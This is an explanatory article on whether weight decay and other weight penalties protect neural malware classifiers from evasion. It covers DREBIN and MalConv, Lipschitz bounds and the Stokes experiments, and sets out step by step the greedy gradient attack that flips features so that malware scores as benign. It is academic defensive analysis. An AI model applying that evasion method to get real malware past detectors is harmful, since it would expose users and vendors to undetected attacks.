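# Weight regularization as a defense against evasion of neural malware classifiers

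## How do neural malware classifiers work, and how are they evaded?

Weight regularization techniques restrain a neural network's weights during training, most often by adding a penalty for large weights to the error that training minimises. Their usual purpose is to stop the network from memorising its training data. Security researchers have also tried them as a defense for malware detectors, reasoning that restrained weights should make a network harder to fool.

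A neural malware classifier is a neural network that takes a program's features or raw bytes and outputs a score indicating whether the program is malicious. In an evasion attack, an attacker changes a malicious program so that it still works but a trained classifier scores it as benign. The evasion rate is the share of initially detected malware that passes as benign after the attack.

Neural classifiers were adopted for malware detection because signatures, the older method, go out of date quickly. A signature is a set of hand-written rules that describe a known family of malware. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) points out that these rules usually miss new malware, even when it does the same thing as the old. A classifier that learns from labelled examples may recognise malware that nobody has catalogued.

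### Three kinds of input

Much of the work on Android malware uses DREBIN, a dataset of 129,013 apps, of which 123,453 are benign and 5,560 malicious. Each app is represented as a list of 545,333 yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests access to the camera, calls a certain system function, or contains a certain web address in its code. Four of the eight feature classes come from the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions, and the other four come from the disassembled code. Network addresses and app components make up about 97 percent of the features, and most of them occur in very few apps. The average app has only 48 features, so almost every entry in its list is "no". Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification*, trained neural networks on this data and described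 all the features as static, meaning they can be extracted without running the app. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, attributes the features outside the manifest to runtime analysis, apparently by mistake.

Most Windows malware authors compress or encrypt ("pack") their files, which makes static features less useful. In *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Classification Models*, Stokes, Wang and colleagues (2017) therefore ran each file in the emulator of a commercial anti-malware engine. They logged the text strings that the program unpacked into memory and its calls to the operating system, with their parameters. From these logs they built binary features for single strings, single call-and-parameter values, and runs of three consecutive calls.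 They kept the 50,000 most informative of tens of millions of candidate features and used a random projection to compress them into 4,000 inputs for the network. After removing duplicates, they had 2,373,671 files, far more than DREBIN offers.

The remaining approach uses no hand-made features. MalConv, the network that Raff and colleagues introduced, reads the bytes of a Windows program directly. As *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* (2018) describes it, MalConv fills shorter files up to 2 MB with a padding symbol and cuts longer ones off. The network then replaces each byte with a learned vector of eight numbers. Raff and colleagues chose this step because byte values have no natural order. Byte 65 may be a letter in one place and part of an instruction in another, and it is no closer in meaning to byte 66 than to byte 200. Next, 128 filters scan the file in non-overlapping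 windows of 500 bytes, and the network keeps only the strongest response from each filter. The position of a telltale passage therefore doesn't matter, which suits a file format whose parts a programmer can rearrange almost at will. A final layer turns the 128 numbers into a probability that the file is malware. A later design, MalConv2, handles files of up to 16 MB, according to *Intra-Section Code Cave Injection for Adversarial Evasion Attacks on Windows PE Malware* (2024), and *Bytes to Threats* (2026) traces the development from convolutional networks to transformers. MalConv remains a common target in research on evasion.

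### From features to a verdict

The standard network of Grosse and colleagues has two hidden layers of 200 neurons. An app enters as a vector x, with x_j = 1 if the app has feature j and 0 if it lacks it. Each neuron p in the first layer computes

h_p = max(0, Σ_j w_jp · x_j + b_p),

where the weights w_jp and the constant b_p come from training. Since every x_j is 0 or 1, the sum just collects the weights of the features that are present, some 48 numbers out of half a million. Switching on one more feature j adds exactly w_jp to it. The second layer repeats the operation on the outputs of the first, and the last layer delivers two numbers, z₀ for benign and z₁ for malicious. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1; the malware score is

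F₁ = e^z₁ / (e^z₀ + e^z₁).

The detector flags the file if the score reaches a threshold. For MalConv, *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2018) puts that threshold at 0.5.

An anti-malware product needs a stricter limit on false positives, because an engine that wrongly flags a legitimate file may delete part of the operating system. Stokes and colleagues therefore aimed for a false positive rate of 0.01 percent, or one false alarm in 10,000 benign files. In the DREBIN dataset, which contains 5,560 malicious apps, a false positive rate of 1 percent would mean about 1,235 false alarms, while a rate of 0.01 percent would mean about 12.

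Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it also moves it closer to the scores of the malware that the detector still catches. A correctly classified sample's margin is the distance between its score and the threshold. The smaller a malware sample's margin, the less an attacker has to lower its score to evade detection. Evasion rates measured at different thresholds are therefore hard to compare.

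### What the attacker knows and may change

The survey *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker's knowledge by five items: the training data, the defense technique, the feature set, the learning algorithm with its parameters, and the detector's answers to queries. A white-box attacker has all five, a black-box attacker has none, and many kinds of grey-box attacker fall in between. According to the survey, the attacker in the experiments of Grosse and colleagues knows everything except the training data. Most researchers would still call that attacker white-box, because the attack needs the trained weights rather than the data.

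Stokes and colleagues assume that the attacker has the model's weights because this is the hardest case for the defender. They add that a model running on customers' computers is much easier to reverse-engineer than one behind a web service. An attacker without the weights can often train a substitute model on the detector's outputs, attack the substitute, and hope that the altered programs also fool the original.

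The changes an attacker is allowed to make matter at least as much as what the attacker knows. In an add-only attack, the attacker may add features or content but remove nothing. Grosse and colleagues add only features in the app's manifest, because each addition takes a single line and doesn't change the app's behaviour. Removing features is riskier. Li and colleagues note that deleting a permission that an Android app uses causes an error when the app runs. Stokes and colleagues still allow removal, assuming that a capable malware author can reach the same goal another way, for instance by saving data to a local file when writing to the Windows registry would reveal that the program is malicious.

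Stokes and colleagues did not check that assumption, since nobody can rewrite by hand the malware in a collection of more than two million files. They used a feature-space attack, which edits feature vectors. A problem-space attack edits the actual program, which must still install, run and function as intended. An edit to a feature vector may not be achievable in a real program, because one change to the code often changes several features at once, and some feature vectors correspond to no working program. This gap is narrower for classifiers that read raw bytes, where the usual attack adds bytes that never execute, either at the end of the file or in gaps between its sections.

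Finally, the attacker has a budget, which for binary features is the number of features the attack may flip. Grosse and colleagues allow 20 to keep an app of average size within the normal range. Malicious apps in DREBIN have 62 features on average, and adding 20 keeps such an app just under the upper quartile of 83. Stokes and colleagues likewise summarise the results of their attacks after 20 changes.

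### Flipping one feature at a time

Most attacks on binary features follow a greedy recipe that goes back to work on images. The attacker needs the input gradient, the derivatives of the score with respect to each input feature, which any deep-learning library computes in one backward pass through the network. In the add-only version of Grosse and colleagues, the attack runs as follows:

1. Compute the derivative of the benign score with respect to every feature.
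2. Among the features that the program lacks and the attacker may add, pick the one with the largest positive derivative. If none is positive, give up.
3. Set that feature to 1 and score the new vector.
4. Stop if the classifier now says "benign" or the budget is spent; otherwise return to step 1.

A toy detector adds up the weights of an app's features and flags the app if the total is zero or more. A malicious app has a total of 1.5. Among the features it lacks, the most useful to the attacker have weights of −0.8, −0.5 and −0.3. Adding the first brings the total to 0.7, the second to 0.2, and the third to −0.1, so three additions are enough to evade detection. In a real network, the useful features change after every step because neurons switch on and off as their sums cross zero, so the attack recomputes the derivatives each time.

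Stokes and colleagues use three versions of the gradient-based attack. One removes the features that most strongly indicate malware, another adds those that most strongly indicate benign software, and a third alternates between the two. They compare each version with a control that picks suitable features at random, to see how much ranking by gradient contributes. Raw bytes are discrete, so an attack can't adjust them directly along the gradient. It instead adjusts the embedding vectors of the added bytes, then replaces each with the nearest vector that belongs to an actual byte.

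The greedy attack evaluates only the next feature change, so it can miss a combination of changes that would have worked. Its evasion rate is therefore a lower bound on what the best attacker with the same knowledge and budget could achieve. A defense can look strong against this attack merely by disrupting how it ranks features.

### Why a flipped bit differs from a nudged pixel

Most theory about fooling neural networks was developed for images, where an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small to see. The fast gradient sign method does this in a single step by moving each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the error. Stokes and colleagues point out that the method requires continuous inputs. A DREBIN feature can only change from 0 to 1, with no values in between, so changing every feature slightly would produce values that no app could have.

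Three measures of the size of a change δ quantify this contrast. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, Σ|δ_j|. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(Σδ_j²). The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, max|δ_j|. If every pixel in a 10,000-pixel image moves by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the change has an L-infinity norm of 0.01, an L2 norm of 1 and an L1 norm of 100. Flipping 20 features of an app gives an L-infinity norm of 1, an L2 norm of about 4.5 and an L1 norm of 20.

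For binary features, the L-infinity norm is useless as a budget because it equals 1 whether the attacker flips one feature or a thousand. Grosse and colleagues use the L1 norm, which counts the flips. None of the three norms is natural for raw bytes. *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries* (2019) points out that there is no clear distance between byte values, and researchers instead count how many bytes the attacker adds or changes. A guarantee proved for small L-infinity changes therefore applies poorly to malware, where the changes are few and large.

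### Penalties on weights

The same norms can measure the size of a network's weights. An L1 penalty adds λ·Σ|w| to the training loss and an L2 penalty adds (λ/2)·Σw², where λ sets the penalty's strength. The L1 penalty pushes every non-zero weight toward zero with equal force and tends to make many of them exactly zero. The L2 penalty pushes harder on larger weights, and rarely makes any of them exactly zero.

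Weight decay skips the penalty and shrinks the weights directly. At each training step it multiplies all of them by a factor slightly below 1 and then makes the usual correction:

w ← (1 − λ)·w − α·g,

where g is the gradient of the loss and α the learning rate. With plain gradient descent this is the L2 penalty in another form. The gradient of (λ′/2)·w² is λ′·w, the learning rate multiplies it, and the two rules agree when λ′ = λ/α. Many software libraries for this reason call their L2 penalty "weight decay".

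An L2 penalty and weight decay are not equivalent under Adam, a widely used optimizer that divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, showed that Adam divides the penalty's gradient by this measure too, so weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than the others. True weight decay shrinks all weights at the same rate. Their variant, AdamW, restores this by applying the shrinkage separately from the scaled step. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) notes that the two also differ under gradient descent with momentum. Stokes and colleagues, who first proposed weight decay as a defense for malware classifiers, describe it as an L2 penalty in the loss and trained with Adam, so by the stricter definition they did not test weight decay.

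Weight regularization can also target properties other than the weights' overall size. Bounding each weight forces the network to base its classification on many features. Other methods target the weights' sign. For example, Kouzemtchenko defines two penalties, N1 and N2, which equal |w| and w² respectively for negative weights and zero for positive ones; the hard version forbids negative weights. Some methods instead penalise sensitivity, the size of the input gradient, which constrains the weights indirectly because the gradient depends on them.

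Researchers define weight regularization differently. Li and colleagues define it as training that minimises the loss plus a regularization term, such as a constraint on the parameters, to make the model less sensitive to altered inputs. They include bounded weights and distillation, in which a network learns from another network's probabilities. Distillation fits the definition only loosely, because it changes the training labels and adds no term for the weights. They put non-negative weights under a separate heading, "verifiable learning", although these do constrain the parameters. Adversarial training, which means training on attacked samples with their true labels, also has its own heading.

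The survey also counts dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, as weight regularization. By that definition, the ordinary networks in these experiments already have some weight regularization. Grosse and colleagues switch off half the neurons in each hidden layer, and Stokes and colleagues use a dropout rate of 25 percent. Comparing a network with weight decay to one "without defense" therefore measures what weight decay adds to a network that already uses dropout.

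## Why would smaller weights make a classifier harder to evade?

Stokes and colleagues proposed weight decay as a defense because smaller weights make the network's function smoother, so a change in the input produces a smaller change in the output. They conjectured that this would protect the classifier, but in their tests the protection was slight. Although the smoothness claim is mathematically sound, it doesn't establish that an attacker needs more changes, because smaller weights also shrink the score that the attacker has to overcome.

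### A detector with a single layer

A linear detector, like the toy detector above, computes f(x) = w·x + b and flags the program if f(x) is zero or more. An attacker who changes x by δ moves the score by w·δ, and the constant b drops out. If the p-norm of δ may be at most ε, Hölder's inequality limits the movement:

|f(x + δ) − f(x)| = |w·δ| ≤ ε · ‖w‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm ‖w‖_q is the dual of the p-norm. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, define the dual norm of w as the largest value of w·δ over all δ of norm at most 1. Some δ therefore reaches the limit, and for a linear detector the inequality is exact as long as the attacker may choose any δ within the budget. Three cases matter in practice:

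| Limit on the change | Dual norm of the weights | Attacker's best change |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity norm at most ε | Σ\|w_j\| | Move every feature by ε against the sign of its weight |
| L2 norm at most ε | √(Σw_j²) | Move in the direction of −w |
| L1 norm at most ε | max\|w_j\| | Spend the whole budget on the feature with the largest weight |

An L2 penalty acts directly on the quantity in the middle row. It also limits the largest weight, which can't exceed √(Σw_j²). It limits the sum of absolute weights less tightly, since that sum can be up to √n times √(Σw_j²) for n features, or about 738 times for the 545,333 features of DREBIN.

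When features are binary, an attacker can change the score less than the table suggests. An attacker with a budget of 20 can't apply all of it to the feature with the largest weight, because each feature can change by at most 1. Flipping k features therefore moves the score by at most the sum of the k largest absolute weights. In an add-only attack, adding a feature helps only if the program lacks it and its weight is negative. The norms include all the weights, so they overstate what such an attacker can do.

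### From one layer to many

A network has no single weight vector, but near a given input its gradient does the same job. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, replace the loss ℓ by its tangent at x:

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ·∇ℓ(x).

The right-hand side is linear in δ, so the earlier argument applies again, and a white-box attacker can increase the loss by at most about ε·‖∇ℓ(x)‖_q. An attacker who computes δ on a substitute model causes a smaller increase, which for L2 changes is this amount multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two models' gradients. In both cases, a smaller input gradient on the target model means a smaller increase in the loss. Demontis and colleagues report that stronger weight decay was associated with smaller gradients in a network for handwritten digits.

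The chain rule shows how the weights enter. The hidden layers apply max(0, ·), an operation known as ReLU. If W₁ to W_L are the weight matrices of the network's L layers, the gradient of a raw output score (before the softmax) is the product

W_L · D_{L−1} · W_{L−1} · … · D₁ · W₁,

where each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is switched on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. If all the matrices shrink and the same neurons stay on, the product shrinks too.

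A gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of one input. The Lipschitz constant covers all inputs at once: it is the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs, for a stated distance. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, the paper that introduced the term "adversarial examples", derived a limit on it from the weights. For L2 distances the derivation takes four steps:

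1. Feed two inputs that differ by r into a layer that computes max(0, Wx + b). Before the max, the results differ by Wr.
2. The length of Wr is at most ‖W‖₂ times the length of r. Here ‖W‖₂ is the spectral norm, the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector.
3. Taking the max with zero never moves two numbers further apart.
4. The output of one layer is the input of the next, so the stretching factors multiply.

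The Lipschitz constant K of the network is therefore at most the product of the layers' spectral norms. Weight decay doesn't act on spectral norms, however. It acts on the sum of squared weights, and two more inequalities close the gap. The Frobenius norm ‖W‖_F of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and it is never smaller than the spectral norm. Let S be the sum of squared weights over all L layers. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, the product of the L squared Frobenius norms is at most the L-th power of their average, S/L. Taking square roots gives

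K ≤ ‖W₁‖₂ · … · ‖W_L‖₂ ≤ ‖W₁‖_F · … · ‖W_L‖_F ≤ (S/L)^(L/2).

Smaller weights make the function smoother in the sense that they lower the upper limit on K. For Grosse and colleagues' network, where L = 3, halving S lowers this limit by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8.

The last step of the argument, from smoothness to security, is less exact. More than a decade after the work of Szegedy and colleagues, *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) still says only that networks with smaller Lipschitz constants are "expected to be more robust".

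### Halving every weight

Evasion depends on the detector's sensitivity and on a sample's margin, which is the gap between the correct class's score and the other class's score. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) state in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* that no change of size ε can alter the decision if the margin is greater than kε, where k is a Lipschitz constant of the margin. Evasion therefore takes a change of at least the margin divided by k. For a linear detector, the smallest change that reaches the threshold is exactly f(x)/‖w‖_q.

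Szegedy and colleagues wrote that "small bounds guarantee that no such examples can appear". That holds only if the gap between the scores stays large as the bounds shrink, but a penalty on the weights can shrink both.

Suppose a linear detector, detector A, gives a malicious app a score of 2.8. The attacker can add five features that the app lacks, with weights of −3, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.2. Adding the first lowers the score to −0.2, so one added feature is enough to evade detection. Halving every weight and the constant b cuts the sum of squared weights to a quarter and, by the argument from smoothness, makes the detector twice as smooth. But it also halves the app's score to 1.4, and adding the first feature, whose weight is now −1.5, lowers the score to −0.1. One added feature still evades detection because the ratio of the score to the size of the largest weight is still 0.93.

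A larger network behaves the same way. In a three-layer network, multiplying every weight matrix by 1/√2 and scaling the constants to match (those of the first layer by 1/√2, those of the second by 1/2, and so on) halves S and divides both the upper limit on the Lipschitz constant and every raw score by 2.8. The network still ranks files in the same order. If the vendor resets the threshold to keep the same false positive rate, the detector flags the same programs as before, and the same altered programs get past it.

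Even the input gradient can be misleading, depending on which quantity the researcher differentiates. In detector A, halving the weights cuts the derivative of the score with respect to the most useful feature from 3 to 1.5 in absolute value. Many networks train on the logarithmic loss, which is ln(1 + e^(−f(x))) for a malicious app. The derivative of that loss rises from 0.17 to 0.30, because the less confident detector is on a steeper part of the loss curve. The detector therefore seems more robust by the first measure and less robust by the second, although the attacker's task hasn't changed.

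In a network with several layers, S can also fall without any score changing. Suppose a hidden neuron has an incoming weight of 4 and an outgoing weight of 1, so its squared weights add up to 17. If both weights are changed to 2 and the neuron's constant is halved, it contributes the same amount to the output, but its squared weights add up to 8. Part of any drop in S under weight decay may come from this rebalancing, so a smaller S after training is weak evidence that the detector has become harder to evade.

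### When a penalty moves the boundary

Training with a penalty differs from training without one and then shrinking the weights, because the optimizer minimises the loss and the penalty together. This may give some features more weight relative to others, and only such a change in relative weight can make a linear detector harder to evade.

The support vector machine, a linear classifier, shows the mechanism most clearly. If a linear detector can separate the training samples, the method requires every malicious sample to score at least 1 and every benign sample at most −1, and it picks the detector with the smallest √(Σw_j²) that meets this requirement. The weights of a solution can't simply be scaled down, because halving them would leave some samples with a score of only 0.5, which violates the requirement. A sample with a score of 1 lies at an L2 distance of 1/√(Σw_j²) from the boundary,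 so under this requirement smaller weights do mean a greater distance.

Suppose two features occur in every benign training app and in none of the malicious ones. A detector with weights of −2 and 0 and a constant of 1 gives malicious apps a score of 1 and benign apps a score of −1. A second detector, with weights of −1 and −1 and the same constant, gives the same scores, but its sum of squared weights is 2 instead of 4, so the penalty favors it. An attacker can evade the first detector by adding only the feature weighted −2, which lowers the score to −1. Adding one feature lowers the second detector's score only to 0, which is still flagged, so the attacker must add both.

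Neural networks usually train on the logarithmic loss, which has no fixed requirement of this kind. Once a detector classifies all its training samples correctly, doubling the weights lowers the loss on each one. In detector A, raising the malicious app's score from 1.4 to 2.8 lowers its loss from 0.22 to 0.06. The weights therefore tend to grow without a penalty, and much of a penalty's effect is to limit that growth.

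Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, work out when this restraint also changes the boundary. They write the score of a linear classifier as ‖w‖·d(x), where ‖w‖ is the L2 norm of the weights and d(x) is the sample's signed distance from the boundary. The norm then acts as a scaling factor inside the loss. If it is large, correctly classified samples contribute almost nothing to the loss, and training concentrates on the misclassified ones, tilting the boundary to accommodate a few awkward samples. If it is small, the logarithmic loss on a sample is close to

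ln 2 − ½·‖w‖·y·d(x),

where y is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. Every sample now counts equally, and minimising the loss means maximising the average distance from the boundary. A strong penalty on ‖w‖ pushes training into this second regime. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) gives the same account of L2 weight decay as a control on the scaling of the loss. According to *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019), the right strength depends on the number of inputs, so a setting that suits a small image may not suit half a million app features.

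Increasing the average distance between the samples and the boundary can make a classifier less accurate. Tanay and Griffin show that when both classes have the same number of samples, this distance equals ½·D·cos θ, where D is the distance between the centers of the two classes and θ is the angle between the weight vector and the line that joins the centers. The distance is greatest when θ is zero, where the direction of the weight vector depends only on the two class averages. They trained support vector machines on pairs of handwritten digits and found that the training error was lowest with a weak penalty, the average distance was greatest with a strong one, and the test error was lowest in between. Szegedy and colleagues had found the same trade-off in linear digit classifiers, where the strongest weight decay more than doubled the distortion needed to fool the model but raised the test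 error from 7.4 to 20 percent. Rescaling the scores can't explain the increase in distortion, because distortion is measured on the input.

Class imbalance in malware data makes the trade-off worse. DREBIN contains about 22 benign apps for each malicious one. When every sample counts equally in the loss, the benign majority lowers the constant b, which lowers the scores of all the malware. A vendor can correct for this by lowering the threshold, but a comparison at a fixed threshold of 0.5 would make the regularized detector look easier to evade than it is.

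### A theorem with a shared budget

Xu and colleagues supply the best-known formal link between weight penalties and robustness. Their classifier minimises the hinge loss, which for a malicious sample is max(0, 1 − f(x)), summed over the training set. They let an adversary disturb the training samples by δ₁, …, δ_m, subject to a limit c on the sum of the disturbances' sizes, and train the classifier against the worst case. If no linear classifier can separate the training samples, this is precisely equivalent to minimising

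c·‖w‖ + the ordinary hinge loss,

where the disturbances are measured in the dual of the norm on w. For the L2 norm, which is its own dual, the penalty is the familiar one without the square, and Xu and colleagues note that the squared version is equivalent for a suitable choice of strength.

The proof starts from the fact that no classifier separates the data, so at least one sample lies on the wrong side of the boundary. The adversary can use the entire budget on that sample and raise its loss by c·‖w‖. Dividing the budget among several samples can't raise the total loss by more, because the loss on each rises by at most ‖w‖ times its share.

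Malware authors don't share a budget of changes, since each can alter their own program by the full amount. Xu and colleagues consider this case too. If each of the m samples may change by c, the total change can reach mc, and the penalty may need to be m times as strong. They call that overly conservative, which is reasonable for random noise because it rarely moves every sample in the worst direction at once, but a malware detector ordinarily faces exactly that situation. For DREBIN, the penalties under the two readings of the theorem differ by a factor of 129,013, the number of apps in the dataset.

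The theorem also assumes a particular shape for the disturbance. Xu and colleagues observe that standard regularization treats it as spherical, meaning that changes are equally easy in every direction. They advise studying how the data vary and choosing the penalty to match. For malware, where adding features is safer than removing them, such a penalty would treat easy and hard changes differently.

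### How loose the limit is

An upper limit on a network's Lipschitz constant is useful only if it is near the true value. Szegedy and colleagues calculated limits between 2.75 and 11 for the eight weight layers of AlexNet, a well-known image classifier. The product of these, which is an upper limit for the whole network, is about 790,000. *Parseval Networks* (2017) points out that the constant can grow exponentially with depth, and that the product of the layers' limits may do so even when the constant doesn't. Multiplying the limits assumes that a change in the input reaches each layer in exactly the direction that layer stretches most, but there is no reason why the output of one layer should line up with the worst direction of the next.

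Huster and colleagues give a minimal example, the function |x|. It never changes faster than its input, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. A network can compute it with two hidden neurons as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The four weights are 1, −1, 1 and 1, and each layer has a spectral norm of √2. The product of the norms, which is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, is therefore 2, twice the true value. The formula based on the sum of squared weights, (S/L)^(L/2) with S = 4 and L = 2, gives the same bound.

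A better choice of weights can't remove the discrepancy. Using the L-infinity norm, Huster and colleagues prove that a ReLU network whose layer norms multiply to at most k can't compute every function with a Lipschitz constant of k. Along a line through the input space, the changes in the slope of the network's output, plus the steepness at both ends, can add up to at most 2k. The function |x| has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its slope changes by 2 and its steepness is 1 at each end, for a total of 4, so k must be at least 2. A wave such as sin(x) has the same Lipschitz constant, but its slope keeps changing, so approximating it ever more closely over its whole length takes an ever larger k.

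This matters for malware detection because some evidence lies in combinations of features. Suppose an app is suspicious if it has exactly one of two features, such as a permission without the matching function call or the call without the permission. For binary features, that rule is |x₁ − x₂|. A heavy penalty on the layer norms discourages the network from learning such a rule, even though the rule is no more sensitive to input changes than a simple one. The detector then loses accuracy without becoming correspondingly smoother.

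Huster and colleagues penalised the product of the layer norms in a two-layer digit classifier. At first, the region in which they could certify its decisions grew. With heavier penalties, accuracy on unaltered digits fell and the certified region eventually stopped growing, on the training data as well as on new data. They blame underfitting, meaning that the penalised networks were too limited to represent a good classifier. Plain weight decay is even less precise. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) observes that L1 weight decay overestimates the damage an attacker can do, even in a one-layer model with several classes, and more so in a deep network.

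In *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016) use the network's Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of all outputs with respect to all inputs, to derive lower limits on the distance between a training sample and the decision boundary. These limits are tighter than those based on weight norms because the Jacobian reflects how the layers act together. They also note that L2 regularization doesn't apply to networks that normalize their weight matrices to a fixed norm, but a penalty on the Jacobian does.

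### A flipped feature is a large step

Both the gradient and the L2 Lipschitz constant come from a setting in which changes are small, but an attacker's changes to malware can be large. Flipping k binary features moves the feature vector an L2 distance of √k, or about 4.5 for a budget of 20 flips. The feature vector of an average malicious app in DREBIN has a length of √62, or about 7.9, so the attacker can move it by more than half its length.

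Over such a distance, the gradient can underestimate or overestimate the change in score. Suppose a hidden neuron computes max(0, 3x_j − 1) and enters the malware score with a weight of −2. For an app without feature j, the neuron is off and the derivative with respect to x_j is zero. Adding the feature raises the neuron's output to 2 and lowers the score by 4. A defender who measured only the input gradient would judge this feature harmless. Now suppose the neuron computes max(0, 0.5 − 3x_j) and enters with a weight of 2. The derivative is −6, but adding the feature switches the neuron off and lowers the score by only 1.

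Demontis and colleagues argue that the tangent can remain fairly accurate over larger changes if the function has little curvature, as they expect of a strongly regularized model. Weight regularization may thus make the gradient more reliable as well as smaller. For image networks, however, *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) found that the sensitivity calculated at individual samples was about three orders of magnitude greater than an empirical estimate of the Lipschitz constant. These high values were real but held only in a small neighborhood of each sample. If malware detectors behave similarly, much of the sensitivity a gradient measures applies only to changes smaller than any flip.

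The Lipschitz constant remains valid for large steps. In the first of the two neurons above, the weights multiply to 6, which is more than the actual drop of 4. But a guarantee based on the constant requires a large margin. If K is the Lipschitz constant of the score for L2 distances, k flips can lower the score by at most K·√k, so evasion takes at least (margin/K)² flips. To guarantee that 20 flips can't evade the classifier, the margin must exceed about 4.5 times K.

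No training method can raise that ratio at will, because the distance between malicious and benign apps limits it. If a malicious and a benign app differ in d features, their scores differ by at most K·√d. With the threshold midway between them, each has a margin of at most half that, and the guarantee covers fewer than d/4 flips. Huster and colleagues prove a matching positive result: when samples of different classes are more than a distance c apart, some function with a Lipschitz constant of 2/c classifies them all correctly and withstands any change smaller than c/2. A guarantee against 20 flips would therefore require the malicious app to differ from the nearest benign one in more than 80 features. Apps in DREBIN have so few features that many pairs are closer than that, so an L2 guarantee of this kind is impossible for them, however small the weights are.

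## Did weight decay reduce evasion when it was tested?

The clearest experiments on malware gave conflicting results. Stokes and colleagues, who proposed the defense, reported that weight decay gave Windows malware detectors little protection, although their abstract is more favorable than their results section. Demontis and colleagues found that a network trained with weight decay was consistently harder to evade with Android malware.

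### Windows malware in an emulator

The Windows experiment appeared as a preprint in 2017 and as a shorter conference paper in 2018, *Attack and Defense of Dynamic Analysis-Based, Adversarial Neural Malware Detection Models*, by Stokes, Wang and colleagues. Both versions tested the conjecture that smoother functions are harder to evade.

Microsoft's anti-malware team supplied 4.5 million files, many of which produced identical feature vectors in the emulator. After the researchers removed duplicates, 2.4 million files remained, of which 43.8 percent were malware. They trained on about 1.52 million files, validated on 269,000 and tested on 581,000. Removing duplicates made the test harder, raising the undefended networks' error rates to between 2.4 and 2.8 times their rates on all files.

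Stokes and colleagues trained networks with one to four hidden layers of 2,000 neurons each, using weight decay strengths D of 0.0001, 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.01 at every depth. They then ran their three gradient-based attacks and the three random controls with full knowledge of the weights, changing up to 20 features one at a time.

If the test set has the same mix as the whole collection, it holds about 326,000 benign files, and the target false positive rate of 0.01 percent allows about 33 false alarms. The undefended network with one hidden layer couldn't meet that target, because its false positive rate jumped straight to more than 0.015 percent. Yet at a threshold of 0.5, the same network had the lowest error rate of the four depths, 1.14 percent. Ordinary accuracy is evidently a poor guide to performance at the threshold a vendor needs.

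Weight decay made detection worse. The share of malware caught at a given false positive rate generally fell as the weight decay strength D increased, and in the conference paper Stokes and colleagues call the results for 0.001 and 0.01 unacceptable. The weakest strength tested, 0.0001, gave the best overall resistance to the attacks. This fits poorly with the conjecture, since the networks with the stronger penalty should have been smoother.

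Two other defenses did better than weight decay. In the ensemble defense, three or five networks decide by majority vote, so an attacker has to fool most of them. It was the most resistant by a clear margin, but it takes more computation to train and use. Distillation came second. It worked better at a temperature of 10 than at 2, where a higher temperature means softer probabilities in the training labels. The conference paper is less favorable to both defenses. It describes distillation's effectiveness as limited and concludes that even an ensemble only makes a gradient-based attack more time-consuming.

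Networks with one hidden layer were the easiest to evade, and resistance grew as layers were added, with or without weight decay. The upper bounds on the Lipschitz constant would not have predicted this, since each extra layer multiplies the bound by another norm, which usually raises it. Deeper networks may really be harder to evade, or the gradient may be a worse guide to large changes in them, so that the greedy attack misses combinations that would have worked. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it compared ranking by gradient only with random choice.

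### The abstract and the results disagree

According to the abstracts of both versions, all three defenses, including weight decay, reduced the number of successful attacks compared with an undefended network. But in the preprint's results section, Stokes and colleagues write that weight decay at its best strength was less effective than distillation and even than the undefended baseline. In the conclusion, they write that it "offers little defense".

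The conference paper omits both remarks. It still has charts for D = 0.0001 and D = 0.0005, and reports that 0.0001 was the better setting and that ensembles did far better than weight decay. It compares weight decay with the undefended network only in the abstract.

There is little sign of new experiments that might explain the deletion. The undefended networks' error rates on distinct feature vectors agree to seven decimal places in the two versions, so the authors evidently kept the same baseline. They may have retrained the networks with weight decay or just cut text to fit a shorter paper.

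The charts also don't show whether weight decay reduced evasion. In the conference paper, the vertical axis ends at 30 percent for the undefended networks and for D = 0.0001, and at 40 percent for D = 0.0005. Plotting software often fits the axis to the tallest bar, so the higher limit is consistent with stronger decay making evasion easier, but it isn't a measured success rate. The axis limits also don't show whether D = 0.0001 was slightly better or worse than no defense.

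The statements may be compatible, because each chart covers 24 combinations of attack and depth (six attacks at four depths), and weight decay could have lowered the success rate in some and raised it in others. The preprint's results section still deserves more trust than the abstract, because it makes a specific comparison and reports a result that counts against the preprint's own proposal. Either way, the experiment gives a vendor no good reason to rely on weight decay.

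For weight decay, the claim in both abstracts that no defense significantly reduced accuracy can apply only to the weaker settings, because the authors rejected the two stronger ones.

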